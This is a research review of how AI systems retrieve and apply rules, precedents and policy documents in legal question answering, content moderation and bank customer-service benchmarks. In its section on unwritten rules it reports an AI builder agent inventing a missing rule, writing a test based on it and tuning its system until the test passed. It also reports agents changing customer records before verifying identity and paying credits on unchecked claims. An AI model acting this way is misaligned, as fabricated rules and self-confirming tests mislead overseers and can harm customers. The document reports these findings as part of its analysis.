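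Jalocha and Michelsen built Danish and Polish tests from questions of this kind that an ordinary search had failed on. The best method had a language model add an explanation to each passage before indexing. It put the correct passage in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Even then, the cited paragraph often ranked above the one that contained the answer.

A program can instead follow the citation. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a simple version for the Japanese Civil Code. The program recognises citations by their standard form and adds the cited articles to the ten it has already found, which usually brings the total to between 11 and 17.

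### Citation-closure retrieval

A set of passages is *closed* under citation if it contains every passage that its members cite. To build one, a system starts with the passages from its search, adds every passage they cite, and repeats this with the added passages until a round adds nothing new. Suppose the search finds article A, which cites B and C, and C cites D. The first round adds B and C, the second adds D, and the third adds nothing.

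Following every citation can return far too many provisions. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) mapped the citations in 12 Korean documents, mostly rules on publicly funded research, ranging from statutes to a staff manual. The largest connected group contained 654 provisions from all 12 documents. A system that followed every link in both directions could start with one of them and retrieve all 654.

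Ju and Lee therefore used a restricted form of closure to define the correct set of rules for each test question. Their retrieval system, RefWalk, follows citations for only one step:

1. A language model extracts the topic of the question and any conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved. For a question about buying a graphics processor for 30 million won or more, the topic is prior approval for equipment purchases and the amount is a condition.
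2. The system prepares three queries: the original question, the topic and conditions alone, and a combination of the two.
3. An embedding search with the combined query finds an initial pool of candidates. The system adds provisions one citation away from up to ten of them, multiplying their scores by 0.7 because the evidence for them is indirect.
4. Another model compares the candidates with each of the three queries and ranks them three times. Each candidate keeps only its best rank, which gives it a score of 1/(60 + rank). The system then lowers the scores of passages from the manual, which has less authority than the statutes.
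5. The language model lists its claims under the provision that supports each one, and then writes an answer from them.

Scoring each passage by its best rank helps when a passage matches only one form of the question. Suppose an exception ranks 1st for the topic query and 40th for the other two, while a general provision ranks 10th for all three. The exception scores 1/61 (0.016) and the general provision scores 1/70 (0.014), so the exception comes first. If the system added each passage's three scores, as a common alternative does, the general provision would come first, with 0.043 to the exception's 0.036.

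### Results on simple and complicated questions

Ju and Lee tested RefWalk on 231 questions. Of these, 56 came from an official FAQ published by a Korean research-funding institute, and a language model wrote the other 175. The model received the governing articles and invented a practical situation that required them, adding details such as a deadline or a type of institution. Automatic checks and a manual review removed unsuitable questions.

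The questions have four levels of difficulty, based on the rules needed to answer them rather than their wording. Level 1 is a simple lookup, usually of a single rule. Level 2 adds a condition or another rule. Level 3 typically involves several documents or at least four rules. Level 4 combines a condition with a complication, such as a penalty or a rule in another document.

The table compares RefWalk with an ordinary embedding search. *Recall* here is the share of governing provisions that appear in the top ten results, and *full set* is the share of questions for which every governing provision appears there.

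| Level | Average number of provisions | Recall, ordinary | Recall, RefWalk | Full set, ordinary | Full set, RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 64.0% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 35.2% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 6.1 | 35.0% | 43.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

Across all questions, RefWalk found the full set of passages 45.9% of the time, against 38.5% for ordinary search. Following citations accounts for a little over half of that improvement. When Ju and Lee added citation-following to an embedding search that already had a reranking model, the share of full sets rose from 39.0% to 43.3%. RefWalk's advantage also depends on how the rules are organised. On 100 questions about American health-privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, even keyword search had a recall of 94%, so there was little room for improvement.

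Tying each claim to a rule mainly made the citations more accurate. With the larger of two Qwen models writing the answers, 68% of RefWalk's citations were correct, compared with 57% when the same system wrote freely and listed its sources at the end. The stricter format also made the model cite slightly fewer of the provisions it needed.

The low scores at levels 3 and 4 probably exaggerate the difficulty of everyday cases. The original FAQ questions needed 2.2 provisions on average, while those written by the model needed 4.1. Some of the provisions may also have been unnecessary. When four practitioners reviewed 60 of the questions, at least two agreed that the supposedly correct set was too large in 20% of cases. They never agreed that a rule was missing.

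### The arithmetic of completeness

A search finds every passage that governs a case much less often than its recall might suggest, because each additional passage is another chance to miss one. If a case has *n* governing passages and the search finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With 90% recall, a search would find all five passages for a case 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 95% recall, it would find all nineteen passages for a case only 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). The missing passage may be a minor cross-reference or an exception that reverses the decision.

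The formula simplifies by assuming that each provision is found independently. At level 4, RefWalk's recall was 43.4% and the average question needed 6.1 provisions, so the formula predicts a full set only about 0.6% of the time, but the actual figure was 10.5%. One reason is that the number of provisions varies, and a full set is much easier to find for questions that need only two or three. Related provisions also tend to share vocabulary, so a query that finds one is more likely to find the others.

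A system that follows references can use one passage to find others, so its chances of finding each passage are no longer independent. Suppose one of five governing passages cites the other four, and a search finds each passage 90% of the time, independently of the others. A system that also follows citations reliably needs to find only the citing passage, so its chance of getting all five rises from 59% to 90%. But if each passage cites only the next, following citations one step from the first reaches only the second. References also tend to run in one direction. An exception usually names the rule it modifies, but the rule may not mention the exception because it was written years earlier.

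### Completing the search for the tubing rule

The marketplace's public policy is unlikely to cite an internal FAQ, so following the policy's citations would not lead to the entry on parts. The entry probably does name the section it explains, so the system needs an index that also lists every text that refers to a given section. Ju and Lee's map stores links in both directions where one document delegates details to another. With such an index, a search for "tubing" that finds only the ban on prescription medical devices can still lead to the FAQ.

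The marketplace can also specify what a complete set must contain, as Ju and Lee did for their benchmark. For example, their correct set for any question involving a penalty had to include the provisions on settling accounts and disqualification. Whenever a listing might fall under a ban, the marketplace could require the definition of the banned item, the entry on its parts and any exceptions. The system would then fetch the FAQ entry whether the seller had written "tubing", "hose" or "infusion set".

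A completeness check can also reveal that the collection lacks a text. If a passage cites a document that isn't there, the system has direct evidence of a rule-knowledge gap and can report which document it needs. About 3% of the citations in Ju and Lee's correct sets pointed to something outside their map. But the check can't detect a missing text that nothing in the collection cites. If the marketplace's FAQ is missing in this way, the check will pass and the system will decide the tubing case without it.

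## Using past rulings as guidance

Even if the marketplace never wrote an FAQ entry on parts, its moderators may have decided hundreds of listings for tubing, cartridges and sensors. Those decisions show where the moderators drew the line, which the phrase "prescription medical devices" alone does not. An AI system can search for the past cases closest to a new listing, much as it searches for written guidance, and decide the new listing consistently with them.

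The weight a past case deserves depends on who decided it. Under Article 2 of Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), as quoted by the digital-rights law database CYRILLA, the Board's earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" if the facts and policies are substantially similar. One moderator's decision on one listing carries much less authority, but fifty moderators deciding similar listings the same way is good evidence of how the marketplace interprets its rule.

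### When cases help more than rules

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines, in three Reddit communities and two groups of people who rated how toxic social media posts were. For each new item, software retrieved the 15 most similar past cases. A person or a language model then marked each case as a precedent or as not applicable because it differed in some important way, and the outcomes of the precedents determined the decision. Other participants and models used the written guidelines.

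In four of the five groups, decisions based on past cases matched the group's judgments more often than decisions based on rules, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The exception was a Reddit community that tends to be lenient about ambiguous posts. Online communities often leave their norms unwritten, so the cases probably supplied guidance that the rules lacked. In such a community, a stored ruling may be the only written guidance on a point the rules don't cover.

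The cases had this effect only when they were binding. People who could look at the cases and then decide however they liked did not do significantly better than people with rules in any of those four groups.

Past cases can also supplement the rules. Mazzoni and Failla tested this by giving two models a full set of rules plus the five most similar past decisions. The cases helped Jev, which returns a choice and a probability instead of written text, more than they helped Laya. In six large Reddit communities, the share of posts on which Jev picked exactly the right rule, or correctly found no violation, rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. On Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the test divided into 41 categories, that share rose from 29.4% to 51.6%. Across a wider range of Reddit communities, it rose by only 5 points. Laya gained about 1 point in the wider range and lost about 1 in the large communities.

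### Class-RAG: examples for a trained classifier

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which researchers at Meta built to check whether prompts typed into generative AI products are safe. Its library held 7,050 example prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe and accompanied by a short explanation from a language model. For every new prompt, the system retrieved the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. It passed all four to Llama 3 8B, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to judge prompts using such examples.

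Adding examples to the library took effect within minutes or hours, while retraining a model took days or weeks. On prompts from an unfamiliar source, Class-RAG's score rose from 0.229 to 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples from that source and one other. The score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

To test how closely the model followed its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and deleted the explanations. The model changed its answer on 99.49% of the safe prompts, calling them unsafe, but on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. A platform with this system could therefore ban something new by editing the library, but might have trouble allowing something it used to ban.

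Another option is to train the model on the cases. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the video platform Kuaishou does this, with updates as often as once a day. The model then doesn't need to search for cases, but moderators cannot correct it by editing a single stored case.

### CaseLaw: retrieved cases that vote

In Class-RAG a language model still makes the decision. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, replaced that step with a vote. They work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform also known as RedNote, and their system handles a post as follows:

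1. A model called NoteCap writes a structured description of the post. It copies out six to eight suspicious phrases word for word, summarises the main claim, and records the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint. It also covers text in images and speech in videos.
2. A second model computes an embedding of the description.
3. A search finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has a label, a written rationale and its own similarity threshold.
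4. A case becomes eligible to vote if its similarity to the new post is at or above its threshold.
5. Each eligible case counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose cases are more similar to the post on average wins.
6. If no case is eligible, or a tie remains, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The researchers set the thresholds using a separate group of labelled posts, balancing the violations that each case helped to catch against the safe posts it wrongly flagged. Cases where the hostility is only implied have higher thresholds, so they apply only to very similar posts.

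NoteCap was trained on 100,000 annotated posts to describe content, not to decide whether it breaks the rules, so the platform can change its policy without retraining NoteCap. NoteCap also copies phrases exactly, because a summary can lose the words that make a post hostile. In a test on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, the system found 64.6% of the unsafe ones when it embedded the raw post, 72.5% with a summary, and 85.2% with NoteCap's description.

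The system also retrieves precedents consistently. When NoteCap described the same 5,000 posts five times, each post's five nearest cases stayed the same. The nearest cases changed for 11.6% of the safe posts when GPT-6.1-sol wrote the descriptions instead.

### A vote on the tubing

Suppose the marketplace uses this method before it has any FAQ entry on parts. A seller lists tubing for an insulin pump, and the search returns five cases:

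| Case | Earlier listing | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Insulin pump with spare tubing | 0.91 | 0.88 | Violation | Yes |
| B | Pump tubing sold with vials of insulin | 0.90 | 0.93 | Violation | No |
| C | Tubing that fits only one prescription pump | 0.87 | 0.80 | Allowed | Yes |
| D | Silicone tubing for pumps or aquariums | 0.84 | 0.82 | Allowed | Yes |
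| E | Hospital ventilator with hoses | 0.79 | 0.85 | Violation | No |

B and E fall short of their similarity thresholds, so they don't count. B is the second most similar case, but its violation lay in the insulin, so its threshold is set high to keep it from counting against ordinary tubing. Of the remaining three cases, C and D were allowed and A was a violation, so the marketplace allows the listing by two votes to one. A simple majority of all five would have removed it, since A, B and E were violations.

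The marketplace then issues its FAQ entry on parts. Moderators change the label on C to "violation" but leave D alone, because its tubing also fits other equipment. The same listing now gets two votes for violation and one for allowed, so the marketplace removes it, although nobody has changed a model or a prompt. If the moderators had deleted C instead, A and D would have tied, and A would have won because it is more similar to the listing.

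### The policy-change experiment

Lu and colleagues tested this kind of update on 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about relations between men and women. Expert moderators gave each post one of four risk levels, from safe to high. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, which lowered the correct level for 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. One exemption covers factual posts about a particular person that don't generalise to all men or all women.

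The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged across the four risk levels with equal weight.

| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Prompted model with old examples | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Prompted model with policy only | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

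CaseLaw lost less than two points, while Class-RAG lost more than twelve. How to interpret this difference between the two designs depends on whether both received the new labels. The researchers updated CaseLaw's library and deliberately left the old labels on the examples for the prompted model. They describe Class-RAG's library as editable but don't say whether they edited it or retrained its classifier.

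The results suggest that they did neither. The prompted model with old examples and Class-RAG each lost about a sixth of their precision and recall. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If a system is right about 79% of the time and keeps following the old policy after a fifth of the correct answers change, it will still be right on 79% of the other four-fifths, which is 63% of all posts. Some of its old mistakes will also match the new labels. Class-RAG's 66% is about what this predicts.

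Another possible explanation is that the exemptions only ever lower the risk level, and Class-RAG had earlier been slow to reclassify unsafe content as safe. Either way, the experiment shows that CaseLaw adapts well once people have relabelled its cases, but not that it would adapt better than Class-RAG given the same labels. The results under the original policy, where CaseLaw led by about five points, are a fairer comparison.

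The experiment is also a weak test of written rules. The model that received only the policy was fairly small and did badly from the start. It lost only about four points when the policy changed, probably because its prompt included the new version.

### The cost of relabelling

The method that Lu and colleagues call "training-free" requires no model training, but it does require work from moderators. Twenty senior moderators labelled the posts in five rounds. In each round, reviewers checked a random 10% without seeing the original labels, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. When a policy changes, moderators search the library by similarity and by keyword for cases the change might affect, read them, and revise their labels and rationales.

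The researchers don't report how long this took or what it cost. The four exemptions fit in a few sentences, but if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed a new label. At half a minute each, that would be about 67 hours of work, not counting the cases that moderators read and left alone.

Those hours also help to explain the result. Moderators had already decided how each exemption applied to thousands of posts, and CaseLaw could draw on their decisions. The same team labelled the test posts, so the library reflected the same interpretation used to score the test. This is an advantage for a platform that wants its system to agree with its own moderators, but the result doesn't show whether their interpretation was right.

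### Similar cases that differ in one important fact

Deciding by similarity can go wrong when two cases are alike except in the fact that matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, calls a difference between a new case and a precedent a "significant distinction" if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down. For the tubing, this might be whether the description ends with "fits no other device" or "fits standard connectors". Two listings that differ only in those words will have very similar embeddings, but under the FAQ entry the marketplace should remove one and allow the other.

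CaseLaw's thresholds offer little protection against this, since a nearly identical case with one decisive difference will pass even a strict threshold. NoteCap might copy the decisive words into its description, but they would still be a small part of what the embedding represents. Chen and Zhang's method deals with the problem more directly because, unlike CaseLaw, it has a person or a model read every retrieved case and set aside those that don't apply.

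The outcome recorded on a past case can sway a language model even when the model has the rule in front of it and the past case differs from the current one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a refund or claims policy, a borderline request and three past cases. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a computer game after three hours of play because an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. All three past customers had the same complaint, but each case also included a fact that weakened it, such as 120 hours of play.

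When the three past cases were marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not approve the request in any of six tries. When only those outcomes were changed to "approve", the model approved it all six times. In one answer, it cited the similar past cases as a reason.

Across 65 borderline requests, changing the outcomes in this way raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points. In a later run, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request and 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Retrieval looks for close matches, so it tends to supply the cases whose outcomes influence the decision most.

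The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the outcomes, DeepSeek approved a request 26 percentage points less often when it saw the request alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak next to stronger ones. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so the model was not just correcting its own mistakes. Even accurate precedents can mislead a model. DeepSeek approved 55% of requests when shown no past cases, but only 44% when shown approvable cases correctly marked "approve".

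A system that counts votes relies entirely on the labels and does not make this comparison between facts. One wrong label among 16 votes will rarely change the result, though several could. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, ignoring the stored outcome. When they deliberately reversed a quarter of the library's labels, concentrating on the cases that the search ranked highest, new decisions shifted by 40 points towards the wrong labels. Rechecking cut this shift to between 5 and 10 points. But the checking model also made mistakes, and the improvement fell short of their target on the measure they had chosen in advance, which counted those mistakes.

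### What belongs in the library

Votes also depend on how many cases of each kind the library holds. Lu and colleagues kept the library at 40,000 cases and changed the mix. When every risk level had the same number of cases, the average F1 was 83.8%. When the most common level had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the average F1 fell to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any level fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

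Ordinary traffic is much more uneven than that. If 2.7% of posts are violations, as is the case among the random Bluesky posts in ModerationBench, there are about 36 permitted posts for each violation. A platform that stored every decision would often have too few violations near a new post to win a vote. The researchers recommend balancing the library as cases are added. Class-RAG avoids the problem by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe examples.

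The mix of cases may also explain two results that seem to conflict. Majumdar and colleagues found that the most similar examples made models flag too many safe posts on ModerationBench. Mazzoni and Failla, using a text version of the same benchmark, found that the five most similar decisions raised Jev's F1 from 73.2% to 79.1%. Majumdar and colleagues chose the nearest examples for each harm label but took the safe ones from a separate collection, so a model judging a harmless post saw 90 similar violations and perhaps no similar safe post. Mazzoni and Failla took the five nearest posts whatever their label, so the model could see both violations and safe posts. The studies also used different models and sources of labels, so the mix may not be the whole explanation.

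Near-duplicates also distort a vote. If a seller has posted the same listing fifty times, copies of it could fill all 16 places, and a moderator's single mistake would count 16 times. In Lu and colleagues' tests, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5% when three-quarters of the library were near-duplicates.

The library also has to be large. Average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, 72.3% with 5,000 and 78.4% with 20,000. A small marketplace with a few hundred decisions about medical devices would probably do better to write down the rule those decisions follow.

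A platform can add cases from its daily operation to the library. CaseLaw keeps these in a separate log, and moderators admit a batch if they agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. A batch of 10,000 could pass with about 500 wrong labels, each of which would then influence later decisions.

### Giving a reason that a user can contest

A seller whose tubing is removed under a written rule can dispute the removal, for example by showing that the tubing fits other equipment. If the marketplace can say only that two similar listings were violations and one was not, the seller has no stated rule to dispute. Class-RAG has a related weakness. Its model was trained to cite examples and explain its answer, but in use it stops after the verdict to save time.

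CaseLaw's stored rationales are a partial remedy. The marketplace could show the seller the rationale for case C, "fits only a prescription pump", and the seller could reply that this tubing is different. That gives a reviewer a specific point to check. But the rationale explains why a moderator removed the earlier listing, not why the new one is like it. The rationales also don't affect the vote, so a poorly reasoned case counts as much as a well-reasoned one. An Oversight Board ruling in such a library would have one vote, the same as a frontline moderator's routine decision.

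The result alone also doesn't show how close the vote was. A post decided by nine votes to seven is treated the same as one decided by sixteen to none. A close vote might mean that moderators disagree about the rule, that the cases differ in a fact missing from the description, or that some of the labels predate a policy change. CaseLaw sends a post to a person only if no case is eligible or the tie-break fails, so most posts with a narrow majority never reach anyone who could find out why the vote was close.

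## How much error remains once the right text is found

A system can find every passage that governs a case and still decide it wrongly. To measure how much error comes from missing text, researchers can test a system on the same cases with no guidance, with a search tool, and with the *gold documents*, which are the governing passages that the test's creators picked in advance. For the insulin-pump tubing, the system would decide from the public policy alone, then with a search of the internal guidance, and then with a prompt that already contains the FAQ entry on parts. If it still gets the tubing wrong with that entry in its prompt, better search would not have helped.

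When a case depends on one short text, supplying that text can remove nearly all the error, as it did in Wu and Xiao's test with an invented vocabulary. Far more error remains when a case depends on many documents and the system also has to act on them.

### τ-Knowledge: a bank with 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) compared all three conditions at a fictional bank. Its test, τ-Banking, has 97 customer-service tasks and 698 documents on the bank's products, fees and internal procedures. The average task needs 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 actions in the bank's software. A language model plays the customer.

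In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The bank's procedure requires the agent to check the age of the account and look for open disputes, replacement cards on order and any unpaid balance. The customer owes $75, so the agent has to arrange payment first. It then checks whether the bank has recently tried to keep this customer, records the reason for closing, and offers to waive the fee for a year because the customer has held the card for more than two years. The agent passes only if the bank's records are exactly right at the end.

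The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model passed. "Best search" is whichever of four search methods worked best for that model. For most models, this was browsing the documents as files with ordinary text-search commands.

| Model | No documents | Best search | Whole collection in prompt | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 2.3 | 24.7 | – | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 36.3 |
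| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | – | 22.4 | – | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | – | 12.4 | – | 15.7 |

Agents without the documents passed at most about 2% of tasks. Many actions require a software tool whose name appears only in the documents. But two of the 97 tasks check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when it has no information, and an agent can pass those without reading anything.

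The low scores with gold documents are more surprising. The best model failed about 60% of the time even with every necessary document in its prompt. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks had checked that each gold set was complete and had worked through at least one correct solution to every task by hand.

### What a perfect search would remove

If a model passes *S* percent of tasks with search and *G* percent with gold documents, a perfect search would remove this share of its failures:

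(*G* − *S*) / (100 − *S*)

For Claude 4.5 Opus, the fraction is (39.7 − 24.7) / (100 − 24.7) = 15.0 / 75.3, or about 20%. For GPT-5.2, it is 7.2 / 74.5, or about 10%. The other models that used reasoning fall between 15% and 21%.

The documents matter even though these shares are small. For both models, search had already provided most of the gain that the right documents could bring. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 37 percentage points higher with gold documents than with no documents, and search accounted for 22 of those points. For GPT-5.2, search accounted for 24 of 32 points.

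The calculation probably also overstates how much of the error came from missing text. An agent given the gold documents gets the relevant text without the irrelevant documents, which can greatly reduce its pass rate. GPT-5.2 passed 32.7% of tasks with only the gold documents, but 11.9% with the whole collection in its prompt, which added roughly 680 documents it didn't need. Search results contain irrelevant documents too, so part of the 15-point improvement for Claude 4.5 Opus may have come from having less to sort through.

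How much an agent finds depends on the agent as well as the search engine. With the same embedding search, Claude 4.5 Opus found 57% of the gold documents and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. The agents write their own queries, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning made about half as many searches per task. But finding more documents did not reliably lead to more passed tasks. With that search engine, GPT-5.2 with reasoning found only 43% of the gold documents but passed 23.5% of tasks, compared with 18.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

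### Newer models

All of these models are now old, and scores have risen quickly. The best result with search rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, when GPT-5.5 took the lead, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). Artificial Analysis runs these tasks itself and lists the results in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. In December, Qwen3.8 Max was first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

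The best agents now pass more tasks when they have to search than the best agent in March did with the gold documents in its prompt. Many of the March failures must therefore have come from the limits of those models rather than from anything permanent about the tasks. Artificial Analysis does not report scores with gold documents, so the share of the leading models' current failures that better search would remove is unknown.

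The more recent *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five cheaper models on τ-Banking, once with an embedding search and once with gold documents. The last column applies the formula above to these results.

| Model | Passed with search | Passed with gold documents | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
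| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.7% | 52.7% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 46.2% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 28.1% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 7.3% | 20.8% | 15% |

For the two DeepSeek models, finding the right text matters much more than it did for the March models. One reason is that they use the text better once they have it, since both beat the earlier record of 39.7%. Another is that Lim and colleagues used a small embedding model for the search, which left more room for improvement. The team ran each task only once per condition, so the 52.7% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

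The pattern makes sense if an agent must both find the right text and apply it correctly. A weak model fails many tasks whether or not it finds the text, so better search does little for it. As models improve at applying rules, a larger share of their remaining failures may come from not finding the right text.

### Why agents fail with the text in the prompt

To find out what went wrong, Shi, Zytek and colleagues had language models explain the failed conversations and then grouped the explanations. They reported four common types of failure, with shares that cover all the conditions together:

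- In about 23% of failures, the agent searched inefficiently or assumed something it should have checked. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents took this to mean credit cards and ignored other kinds of account.
- In about 14.5%, it mishandled products that affect one another. One customer wanted the best savings rate, and many agents recommended a credit card that raises the rate on a savings account, although a different savings account paid more without it.
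- In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order. One task has a customer who wants to close an old account and then open a business account. The bank refuses business accounts to anyone with a closed account, so the agent has to open the new one first.
- In about 4%, it believed the customer without checking. One customer claimed that the bank had approved several disputes, and many agents paid the credits even though the bank's software had just shown a dispute still under review.

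In the unchecked claim, the rule was clear, and the agent could have looked up whether the bank had approved the disputes but did not. The wrong order was a planning error. None of the four types is simply a misread rule, and together they cover less than half of the failures, so the 60% that remained with gold documents does not measure how often a good model misreads policy.

Small error rates also compound, because a task counts as complete only if every action is right. An agent that got each of ten actions right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 39% of tasks (0.91¹⁰), which is close to the best score with gold documents. This affects a content moderator who makes one decision per case less.

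Lim and colleagues measured individual changes to the bank's records as well as whole tasks. With gold documents, 76% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's changes were correct, compared with 68% when it had to search. This 8-point improvement is much smaller than the 38-point improvement in completed tasks. But the measure of individual changes leaves out those the agent should have made and didn't, and an agent that never finds a procedure will often do nothing.

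Some of the remaining error is inconsistency. Shi, Zytek and colleagues ran each task four times, and with gold documents, Claude 4.5 Opus passed 39.7% of all attempts but only 26.8% of tasks on every attempt. About a third of its successes were therefore on tasks that it failed at least once with the same documents. The documents were sufficient for those tasks, but the agent did not use them reliably.

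An agent can also ignore a rule that is short, clear and always in its prompt. The standing instructions for τ-Banking tell the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing that customer's records. Lim and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, working with gold documents, changed records before verifying identity in 41.7% of tasks. When they added about 4,600 tokens of written procedures, including reminders about verification, violations fell to 15.6% of tasks, but the model's pass rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

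For a rule as simple as verifying the customer before changing a record, a check in the software was more dependable than repeating the rule in the prompt. Lim and colleagues tested such a check on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had broken the rule in 4.3% of tasks. The software blocked every attempt to change a record until the agent had verified the customer. With the check in place, all 467 changes came after verification, and the model passed about as many tasks as before (49.0% against 46.2%).

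The added procedures were more useful when the agent lacked information. Lim and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent passed either with the procedures or without them, but not both. Agents passed with the procedures in only 42% of these tasks when they were given the gold documents, but in 63% when they had to search. Extra guidance seems to help mainly when it replaces text that the search missed.

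### Rules that search does not reach

Gold-document tests cover only rules that somebody has written down. On some tasks in τ^τ-Bench, Shi and colleagues left 20 to 25 requirements out of the records, so the AI agents building the customer-service system had to ask the simulated client for them.

Systems scored 0.16 on average when their builders never asked the client anything, and 0.50 when their builders asked four or more questions. The score is roughly the share of test conversations that the finished system handles correctly, minus a penalty for overspending. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, and more capable builders may have asked more questions, so asking may not explain the whole difference.

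In two cases, builders had clear evidence that they were missing a rule, and asking a question could have helped. One builder found a reference to a memo on the minimum amount needed to fund an account. It searched for the memo three times, decided that the gap was part of the task, and submitted its system without the rule. The client knew the figure, $2,500, and would have supplied it if asked. The other builder could not find a document that the records cited, so it made up the rule, wrote a test based on it, and adjusted its system until the test passed.

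Builders can also fail to find rules that are written down. On the largest collection, about 1,700 files of banking records, each builder ran 22 to 53 keyword searches and opened fewer than 80 files, although they had hours to work and could have read far more. The finished systems passed about 1% of the test conversations. A keyword search works if the builder already knows what to look for, but a rule may appear only in passing, in a customer call transcript or a staff email.

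One of the benchmark's authors, an expert who knew all the rules, worked with an AI model to build reference systems that passed 79.8% of the banking conversations, while the best AI builder's systems passed 9.0%. The expert's setup is close to a gold condition for the whole job of building a system, and its result suggests that careful design can remove much of the error that remained in the gold runs of τ-Knowledge. But the expert also measured several systems and chose the best one for each task, so the 79.8% reflects more than knowledge of the rules.

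### Assistants that answer questions about regulation

An assistant that answers questions about a law has an easier job than a bank agent, since it only has to say what the rule requires. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight systems on 110 questions about the EU AI Act. Five were purpose-built assistants from companies and a university lab, and three were ready-made systems for comparison. One of the three, a basic retrieval system, gave GPT-5.5 the five passages of the Act that best matched each question.

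For every question, an expert wrote up to five points that a correct answer must contain. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained all of them, and the percentage of expected provisions that each system cited, down to the numbered paragraph. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

| System | Fully correct answers | Expected provisions cited |
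|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 66.0% |

Basic retrieval matched the best purpose-built assistants on correctness. It cited 98.5% of the expected articles and annexes when citations did not have to match the exact paragraph. About one answer in ten still lacked a required point, so most of those errors probably did not come from failing to find the right part of the Act. Across all the systems, correct answers were only weakly correlated with correct citations.

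The results don't show how much retrieval contributed, because no system had to answer without it. Unlike a company's private guidance, the AI Act is public and people have written about it at length, so GPT-5.5 may have learned much of it in training.

Some of the common errors were clear omissions. One question described a contractor that licenses an AI system, adapts it and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor has the duties of both a provider and a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system), but most answers left out the deployer's duties. A system that gave such an answer may have found several of the governing passages and missed one.

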